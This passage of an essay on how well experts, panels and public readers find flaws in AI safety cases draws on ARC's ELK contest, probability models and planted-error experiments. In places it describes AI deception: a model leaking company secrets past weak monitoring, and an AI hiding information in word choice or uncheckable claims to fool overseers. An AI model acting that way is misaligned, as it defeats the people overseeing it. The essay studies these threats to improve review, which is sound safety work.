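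METR had withdrawn three objections after Anthropic answered them privately. Barrett's team had no such exchange with DeepMind, so DeepMind may have good answers to some of its objections. There could also be serious errors that the team had no chance of suspecting, because a false statement about how DeepMind trained the model, like the one Anthropic corrected after METR's questions, might look reasonable.

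The review also came late. It is dated April 2026, eleven months after the safety case, which DeepMind expected to remain valid for the model's immediate successors for about four months. The work took only about three of those eleven months, and six people working full time could have done it in roughly three weeks. When a developer simply publishes a document, nobody is responsible for starting a review before the decision is made.

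Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish the structure of a safety case's argument, its assumptions and at least some of the evidence. If a developer has to withhold evidence, they recommend that it state that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Readers would then know which steps they were taking on trust. The researchers also recognised that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and tried to keep their own criticism constructive.

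### Reviews on forums

Most public review is much less thorough. On LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, one reader summarised Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report and identified the threat that Anthropic seemed least able to rule out, which was a model leaking secrets to harm the company. Monitoring for such leaks was weak, and there were moderate grounds for thinking that the model was not inclined to leak secrets. The reader was not convinced that the threat was important and did not pursue it. Even Mowshowitz, a far more committed public reader of these reports, wanted an outside review of the next one.

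Some people have tried to get more careful reviews out of such forums. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) announced a project with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret to review posts in depth on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research. adamShimi answered "I don't know" to the question of how to write a good review, but the three hoped to learn what makes a review useful and eventually write guidelines.

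Five people suggested posts to review, and each included at least one of their own. One listed five posts whose claims he was confident about and wanted others to try to refute, and said that "true but not useful" would be a fair objection. Another had written a post that had never received feedback. These authors were willing to have their work attacked, but only three people volunteered to do it.

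One of the five, Daniel Kokotajlo, advised the reviewers to start with the posts that had the most reader votes, because a mistake in a popular post misleads more people. This makes sense for three people with limited time, but it would miss a dangerous error in an overlooked post. The group reviewed one of Kokotajlo's own posts, about what AI could do with vastly more computing power. An organiser of LessWrong's annual review later agreed that one of the group's main criticisms did not fairly describe the post's argument, so public reviews also need to be checked closely for mistakes.

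Researchers have also complained that comments on alignment work tend to repeat old disagreements about whether the work is worth doing and rarely examine its details. This is partly because detailed public feedback takes much more effort to write than an argument about importance. One researcher who often gave colleagues private feedback guessed that making it public would take about ten times as much work, because strangers would have to be able to follow it and it would have to meet a higher standard. Arguing about importance is a poor use of reviewers' time on a safety case, since everyone may already agree that a risk matters and still not know whether the monitor for it works.

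Public review can leave many posts unreviewed even when it is organised, as in LessWrong's annual review, where users reassess older posts on AI and other subjects. According to *Review Voting Thread*, halfway through the second annual review users had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews, compared with 118 reviews the year before. At least 70 of the nominated posts therefore had no review at that point.

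### Paying for attention

The new Alignment Journal is meant to make careful review worth an expert's time. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, forums often lack deep expert review except for the most popular work, and the journal's organisers plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review was excellent. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract". An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

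The reviewer abstract is a public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. It preserves some of what reviewers learned, which a decision to accept or reject would not. During the review, the organisers keep the discussion confidential and the reviewers anonymous because they think public exchanges make people less honest and more defensive. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. The organisers also plan to announce submitted papers so that anyone can volunteer to review one, though the editors would choose among the volunteers by expertise.

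The organisers tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered up to $500 per reviewer, at a cost of about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond to authors afterwards, and the abstracts caused little conflict. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of it. The trial did not show whether the money led reviewers to find more errors.

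However, the journal would probably reject most safety cases. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* asks for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model". The editors will decline tests of a model's abilities that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance, and are unlikely to review work on AI governance for now. DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would be unlikely to qualify, though a refutation of its general premise about stealth might. In September 2026 the editors were inviting their first papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

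The journal will publish reviewer abstracts only for accepted papers. An author who dislikes the abstract and cannot get it changed may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing. Under the tentative rules, reviewers could still post their comments elsewhere. If they don't, the public may never hear about a serious flaw that kept a paper from being published, and another developer could make the same mistake.

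### A contest with counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, paid members of the public to propose solutions to a safety problem, then looked for ways the proposals could fail. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is how to train an AI to answer questions honestly when it knows something that people can't see. For example, an AI might predict what a camera will show in a room with a diamond, and a thief might steal the diamond and hack the camera so that the diamond still appears safe. The AI may know what happened, but training could produce a "human simulator", which answers as a person watching the camera would, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows.

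According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new one could break it. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later proposals also had to survive. Ordinary forum debate often lacks such a shared record of known flaws, so people can keep raising and answering the same objection.

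Some entrants suggested rewarding an AI whose answers changed with what was really happening, since a human simulator would give the same answers whether the diamond was safe or the camera was hacked. ARC replied that the AI could vary its answers at random. Others suggested rewarding answers that helped a second AI with some task, but ARC pointed out that the first AI could hide useful information in its choice of words. Entrants then limited the wording and required answers to be consistent with one another. ARC answered that the AI could encode the information in claims nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC thought this last counterexample needed a substantially more pessimistic assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes anyway.

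The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the most promising new idea. ARC had judged only 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, so most entries came in the last month.

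Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and it could group about 90% of them into a few families. These may be the natural approaches to try, and the entrants may also have been led towards the same ideas because they all started from ARC's description of the problem. Either way, the 197 entries represented far fewer than 197 independent attempts. Not all the successful entrants were newcomers. Those ARC listed beside the leading ideas include Mary Phuong and Victoria Krakovna, who later helped write DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

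A public contest to attack the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-oss model drew more than 600 submissions, and fifteen teams later presented their work, according to Durner, who took part.

In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest, the public mostly supplied the designs, and the organisers did most of the checking. *Consider trying the ELK contest I am* says that ARC had two people at the time, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and that the contest existed mostly to find people to hire. Reviewing the 197 entries at two hours each would take one person almost ten weeks of full-time work. ARC acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct.

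## Theory: how number, skill and independence affect what is found

The Alignment Research Center's contest had fewer independent attempts than entries, and a review can similarly have fewer independent searches for flaws than reviewers. Simple probability shows how much a review gains from having more reviewers, better reviewers, or reviewers who think differently from each other.

### One flaw and several reviewers

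Suppose a safety design contains one flaw and each reviewer has the same probability *p* of finding it, called the detection probability. A single reviewer misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Five specialists who each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw will all miss it 17% of the time (0.7^5), while two hundred casual readers who each have a 1% chance will all miss it 13% of the time (0.99^200). The readers as a group are slightly more likely to find the flaw, even though each of them is far less likely to find it than a specialist is. This is the arithmetic behind the open-source saying that many eyes make bugs easy to find.

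The comparison depends heavily on the invented 1% figure. If casual readers have a 0.1% chance instead, 200 of them miss the flaw 82% of the time, and it would take about 1,800 to match the five specialists. The specialists' 30% is no more reliable. If the flaw lies outside their field and each has only the original 1% chance of spotting it, all five miss it 95% of the time. And if finding the flaw requires a test log that the reviewers can't open, *p* is zero and no number of them will find it.

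The formula also assumes that one person's discovery is enough. This holds if the finder can convince the others that the flaw is real, but it may not hold for a panel that gives a joint verdict. At *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five members finds the flaw is 83%, but the chance that three or more find it on their own is 16%. A panel whose members trust their own first reading over a colleague's objection could lose most of its advantage.

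### Some flaws are harder than others

When some flaws are harder to find than others, extra reviewers help less than the average detection probability suggests. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and no chance of finding any in the other half. A reviewer then finds 30% of the flaws on average. Five independent reviewers together miss about 1% of the first half (0.4^5) and all of the second. That is about 50% of all the flaws, compared with the 17% predicted from the average (0.7^5), and a hundred such reviewers would do hardly any better.

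The mathematics for this comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written versions fail independently only if the share of all possible programmers who would get an input wrong is practically the same for every input. They thought this unlikely in most applications.

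They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not 0.25. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the chance of tails. The same holds for two reviewers. The probability that both miss a random flaw is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across flaws. In the example with two kinds of flaw, the miss rates are 0.4 and 1, so the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.09. Two reviewers therefore miss 58% of the flaws instead of 49%.

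When one reviewer misses a flaw, the chance that it is one of the invisible kind rises from 50% to 71%, and the next reviewer's chance of finding it falls from 30% to 17%. After five reviewers have missed it, a sixth has less than a 1% chance of finding it.

Small variations in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed to reach a very low failure rate. In a hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that getting the chance of system failure below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently. They had to invent the spread of difficulty because almost no data existed. They also showed that adding versions can make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote among five of them is wrong 68% of the time. A panel that votes on whether an argument is sound would have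 the same problem with an error that most people in its field make.

### Reviewers who find different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended this theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to reviewing a safety design. The chance that two different methods both miss a random fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across faults. The covariance is positive if both methods tend to miss the same faults. If each is good at finding what the other misses, the covariance is negative and the two methods together find more faults than independent methods would.

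To illustrate this, Littlewood and colleagues used data on students who looked for eight known faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. One group read the code and the other ran tests. In the second program, 81% of the code readers missed a fault that 28% of the testers missed, while 94% of the testers missed another that 15% of the readers missed. The full set of miss rates implies that two code readers would together miss 25% of the faults, two testers 33%, and one of each 18%. The mixed pair would have missed 22% if the two methods' misses had been independent. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair would still miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers. The students did not work in pairs, so these pair results are calculated from individual ones.

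The gain can be much bigger when reviewers cannot see some of the flaws at all. Suppose one of the five reviewers who miss about half of the flaws is replaced by an engineer who knows the developer's network and has a 50% chance of finding each flaw the others can't see. Even if the engineer finds none of the flaws the others can see, the panel's miss rate falls from about 50% to 26%. Adding a sixth reviewer like the first five would leave it at about 50%.

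### A blind spot that everyone shares

Sometimes no available reviewer has the perspective needed to find a flaw. Everyone may wrongly believe, for example, that a model cannot recognise a certain test, or that all traffic passes through a monitor. If a flaw has a 30% chance of lying in such a shared blind spot, the five specialists miss it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17, or 42%, and the 200 casual readers with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.13, or 39%.

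Doubling the panel to ten members lowers its miss rate only to 32%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 30%. If the organisers instead keep five members but choose them so that the chance of a shared blind spot falls to 10%, the miss rate drops to 25%. The open review may have an advantage here, if someone among the 200 comes from a field that a panel's organisers would not have thought of. But their number won't help if they all learned the subject from the same few papers.

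### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested several million times.

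Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the rounded numbers their programs used. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero. The researchers did not think the specification caused these mistakes. Students from both universities made them, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared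 several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that debugging may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true of safety cases, a developer's own staff will already have removed the flaws that most people would notice. Outside reviewers will then face a harder set of flaws than the developer did, and will be less likely to find a typical one than their record on unreviewed documents suggests.

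The researchers warned that their result might not hold for other programs, and the versions were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Later work mostly supports the main finding. Littlewood and colleagues cite a second experiment, published in 1991, in which failures were also highly dependent, though several versions together were still considerably more reliable than one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) says that the independence assumption had "been shown not to be tenable" and that the actual degree of dependence is hard to measure.

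Writing a program is different from reviewing one, so the exact tenfold excess does not carry over to safety reviews. The mechanism probably does, because a person who forgets the zero-degree case when writing a program could easily miss the same omission in someone else's. The question has recently become practical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one. A developer could just as cheaply have fifty copies of a model review a safety case, but if the copies share their training, they may also share their blind spots, perhaps more than the 27 students did.

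### Guessing what nobody found

The overlap between two reviewers' separate findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws both of them missed. If one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16 different flaws, so both missed an estimated 4. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

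The estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose a document has 30 flaws, of which 10 are easy and 20 are hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average each finds 11, with about 8.3 in common, so together they find nearly 14 different flaws. The formula gives a total of about 15, so they would conclude that they had missed about one flaw. They would actually have missed about 16.

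El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 such situations, each with 30 defects and 1,000 inspections. The formula's median estimate was too low in every situation. It was only 3% too low when two highly capable inspectors looked for easy defects. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard and the inspectors were average, it was 60% too low, at 12 defects instead of 30. In about a tenth of those inspections, the two inspectors found no defects in common, so the formula required dividing by zero and gave no estimate.

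Estimates based on real reviewers' findings show the same bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tried several versions of the method on the findings of NASA software professionals, who had read documents whose defects the researchers already knew. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved their estimates with a correction based on past experience. Reviewers of AI safety designs don't have much of that experience yet.

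Copying also makes the estimated total too low. If one group reads the other's draft, as METR did with Anthropic's internal reviews, their findings overlap more and fewer flaws appear to remain unseen. Specialisation can make the estimate far too high, because two reviewers who divide a safety case between them may have almost no findings in common.

### When everyone leaves the checking to others

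The calculations so far treat *p* as fixed while *n* grows. In practice, each reader may check less carefully in a bigger crowd, assuming that others have already checked, which is called free-riding. If 200 readers each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the crowd misses it 13% of the time. If doubling the audience to 400 halves each reader's chance, the miss rate stays at 13%. If each reader's chance instead falls to 0.2%, the miss rate rises to 45%.

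Game theorists study this as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose anyone who checks a document will find its flaw, and the effort of checking is a tenth as large as the benefit each reader gets if somebody finds it. A lone reader will check. With two or more, each would prefer that someone else did it, and if they cannot coordinate, each will check only some of the time. In equilibrium, checking and not checking are equally attractive to each reader, which happens when the chance that none of the others checks is one in ten. The chance that nobody checks is then 1% with two readers, about 6% with five and about 10% with 200.

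That limit equals the effort of checking divided by the benefit to a reader. If the effort is half as large as the benefit, a large crowd leaves the document unchecked about half the time, and if the effort exceeds the benefit, nobody checks. Effort may often exceed benefit for safety cases, since the review of DeepMind's took about four person-months and a member of the public gets only a tiny share of the benefit of a safer model. Credit or payment for finding a flaw makes checking more attractive, but it does little to motivate someone who expects to spend a month confirming that a section is sound.

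Free-riding also happens on panels. A statistician may leave the network diagram to the security expert, who assumes that the developer's own engineers have checked it. An organiser can assign each section to a named person and ask what that person did, but can't do this with anonymous readers. A public list of which sections people had checked, and how, would still show newcomers which sections needed more checking.

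### When the safety argument may be wrong

A missed flaw matters most when a document claims that the risk is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for "the argument is sound". The full probability is

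P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

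The flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical articles would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The actual retraction rate was about 0.006%. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious errors, since badly wrong articles aren't always retracted.

They also divide an argument into background theory, the model built from that theory, and calculations, each of which can fail. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculations 99%, the whole argument has about an 88% chance of being sound. In an AI safety case, the assumption that all traffic passes through a monitor is part of the model, so a reviewer who only rechecks the calculations will not find out if it is false.

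Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might produce a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The paper argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. No group of human reviewers could reduce that chance to anywhere near 10^−40.

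Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an argument can lower the risk as well as raise it, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They add that although every argument might be flawed, a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that both are wrong. But independence is also hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. The independence of two safety arguments from the same company would be even harder to test.

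The formula can also be used to estimate how much risk remains after a review finds nothing. Suppose a safety case states a yearly risk of one in ten million, a fifth of such cases have a fatal flaw before review, and a flawed case means a yearly risk of one in a thousand. The five specialists would miss a flaw 17% of the time, so if they find nothing, the chance of a hidden flaw falls from 20% to 4%. The yearly risk is then about one in 25,000, or 400 times the stated figure. With the shared blind spot, the chance of a hidden flaw falls only to 9%, and the risk is over 900 times the stated figure.

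Reducing the risk from hidden flaws to one in ten million would take 22 such specialists if they were independent. If there were a 30% chance that they shared a blind spot, no number would be enough. A developer could then improve safety more by reducing the harm if the argument were wrong than by adding reviewers, for example by restricting what the system can reach.

### What each format should find

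Small expert panels should be good at finding difficult flaws in their members' own fields and bad at finding other flaws. Once a panel has four or five members, adding someone from a different field will usually help more than adding another person from the same field. Open review should be good at finding flaws that are visible in the published text but take knowledge the organisers would not have thought to look for, if enough people read the relevant part.

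Whether restricted review beats open review depends largely on how many of the flaws are hidden in private material. Suppose three outsiders with full access each have a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. Together they miss 34% of the flaws. Two hundred readers of the public version, each with a 1% chance, miss 13% of the flaws visible in that version and all of the hidden ones. The three outsiders do better only if more than about a quarter of the flaws are hidden. If a quarter are hidden and both groups review the case, together they miss only about 12%, provided that their misses are independent.

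These predictions are only as accurate as the numbers that go into them. Researchers can measure detection probabilities by planting errors in documents, but they need separate figures for each kind of flaw and each kind of reviewer, because an average hides variation that can make the predictions wrong. They also need to know how often different groups miss the same flaws, and what share of serious flaws cannot be found from the published version. For open review, someone has to record how many people examined each section and how closely. Otherwise, a lack of objections to a public safety case could mean either that it is sound or that nobody read it carefully.

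## Experiments that plant errors and count what reviewers find

Medical journals have run large experiments with planted errors, and software engineers have done the same with programs and specifications. These experiments provide measured detection probabilities to replace some of the invented ones, at least for documents much shorter and more conventional than an AI safety case.

### What medical reviewers found

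Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a later, larger BMJ trial. It sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. It is therefore reasonable to model the average BMJ reviewer as a specialist with a 30% chance of finding a given major error.

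Reviewers noticed some errors much more often than others. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors that concern a study's context.

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues tested something closer to the argument of a safety case by giving reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. They could have caught this by comparing the two, without access to private records. This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that outside readers will at least catch faulty inferences.

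Reviewers may know of more errors than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting subject of the experiment with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three, and offering a fuller review, which the editors never requested. She suspected that many others had also written a quick paragraph to get the paper rejected and gone back to work.

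Stopping early after deciding to reject a paper probably lowered the counts, but it can't account for all the missed errors. In Schroter's trial, reviewers who did not reject the paper had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who rejected it. A developer who wants a complete list of errors should still ask for one, because a reviewer who thinks the safety case has already failed has little reason to continue.

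The reviewers also spent little time on each paper, averaging just under two hours in a BMJ trial of training, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent about four months of working time on it. The detection rates from medicine are therefore a much better guide to what a quick expert reading would catch than to what an investigation of that length would.

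### Blinding, signing and training

Godlee and her colleagues mainly tested whether changing the rules of review would help. They removed the authors' names from some copies and asked some reviewers to sign their reports. Reviewers under the four combinations found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, with no statistically significant differences. Another group, which did not know it was in a study, had similar results, so the other reviewers probably did not work harder because they were being studied.

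Open reviewers usually sign their criticisms, so the effect of signing matters when comparing review formats. In this trial, signing did not lead reviewers to find more or fewer weaknesses. But a signed report to an editor brings no public credit, so the trial could not show how such credit would affect reviewers. Hiding the authors' identities roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, though reviewers found about as many weaknesses either way.

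Schroter's team compared reviewers who received face-to-face training, reviewers who received a self-study package, and an untrained group. According to ASAPbio, which keeps a register of peer-review experiments, both trained groups found significantly more major errors after training, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

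Choosing reviewers well seems to help more. Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared editors' ratings of reviewers with the number of flaws those reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance or agreed with the journal's final decision was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found. Panel organisers should therefore look at candidates' past reviews and give less weight to whether their verdicts matched everyone else's.

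The spread of scores in Schroter's trial also points to real differences between reviewers. On the first paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally able and careful, and had found each error independently with the same probability, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. If some errors were harder to find than others, the expected spread would be even smaller. The rest of the spread has to come from differences in skill or effort, or from reviewers who, like Greenhalgh, chose to stop.

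### From one reviewer to ten

These trials measured individual reviewers, so the number of errors a group would find has to be calculated, and the result depends on how much the errors vary in difficulty. The table uses the trials' average of about 2.6 major errors found out of nine and assumes that reviewers work independently. In the middle column, every error is equally easy to find. In the right-hand column, each reviewer has a 47% chance of finding each of five errors and a 6% chance of finding each of the other four, which gives the same average.

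| Reviewers | Errors found if all nine are equally easy | Errors found if five are easier and four are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

Under either assumption, a second reviewer finds between one and a half and two more errors on average, and a tenth finds about a seventh of an error or less. But ten reviewers together miss almost no errors in one column and about a quarter of them in the other, nearly all hard ones. The right-hand column is probably more accurate, since reviewers in the real trial found biased randomisation far more often than the average error.

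Large audiences can also miss most errors. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions 260 readers who missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If that is an average, each reader found about two. Finding such discrepancies, for example a number in a table that contradicts the text, takes tedious cross-checking but no special knowledge. Readers seldom do much cross-checking unless they are assigned to do it.

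### Hired security reviewers

Reviewing a program for security weaknesses is closer to reviewing an AI system's safeguards, because the reviewer has to imagine what an attacker would do. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so choosing reviewers by years of experience might not have helped.

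Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, perhaps because some people have a lower threshold for speaking up. If the organisers of an open review ignore anyone who has been wrong a few times, they may lose some of their best finders, but they need enough skilled staff to investigate every report.

Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. In another experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They found the weakness much more easily when the code made a familiar kind of attack visible. Telling them to look for the problem helped, but many still could not find it without the familiar attack. A reviewer of an AI safety case may likewise notice that a monitor fails to block file transfers, which is an old security problem, but overlook a route to harm that has no precedent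 in ordinary software.

### Dividing the work and reading alone

Software teams often check a requirements specification, the document that states what a program must do, by having several people read it separately and then meet to collect the faults. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili tested whether the reading method matters. They put 48 graduate students into teams of three. Some students used no set method, and others used a general checklist. The rest followed "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. Each member of a team looked for a different class.

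The students with scenarios found more faults than either other group. They did better on the faults their own scenario targeted and no worse on the rest. Students with a checklist did no better than those with no method, perhaps because everyone using a checklist looks for the same long list of things.

This is one of the more useful results in the literature for a small panel, because applying it needs no extra resources. On a panel reviewing the file-smuggling case, one member could trace every connection out of the network, another could recalculate what the 200 tests can show, and a third could list harms that don't involve smuggling. Barrett's team, which reviewed DeepMind's safety case, found that assignments could distract people from good points outside their assigned areas. The students showed no such loss, but their documents were much smaller, and the experimenters had designed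 the scenarios around faults that specifications were known to contain.

The meetings brought no net gain. Teams noticed some new faults when they met, but they lost about as many, because a member who had found a fault alone did not always report it to the group. When Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers, the scenarios again did better and the meetings again brought no net gain.

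So reviewers do most of the searching while reading alone, and a panel that keeps only the findings its members agree on at the meeting can end up with fewer than they brought. A meeting may still be needed to decide which objections are right or how serious they are, but the experiment did not measure this. An organiser can avoid losing findings by collecting them in writing before the meeting and answering each one, even if a colleague persuades the reviewer who raised it to drop it.

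Joint verdicts also vary from one committee to another. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would have rejected 75% of those accepted by the first. The committees therefore did better than chance, but not by enough for an author to rely on one verdict. Two panels could similarly reach opposite conclusions about a borderline safety case without either having made an unusual mistake.

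### AI reviewers, criticism by criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, rather than planting errors in the papers. The judging took 469 hours. The journals' own reviewers had written some of the criticisms, and three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, had written the rest. For each paper, a model could open the supplementary files and code, search the web, and raise up to five points. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not look up the published reviews.

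The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then judged whether a correct criticism was significant and had enough evidence behind it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
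|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The models raised false alarms about twice as often as the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. Some of the false alarms may be matters of opinion, since two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models are probably at least this accurate.

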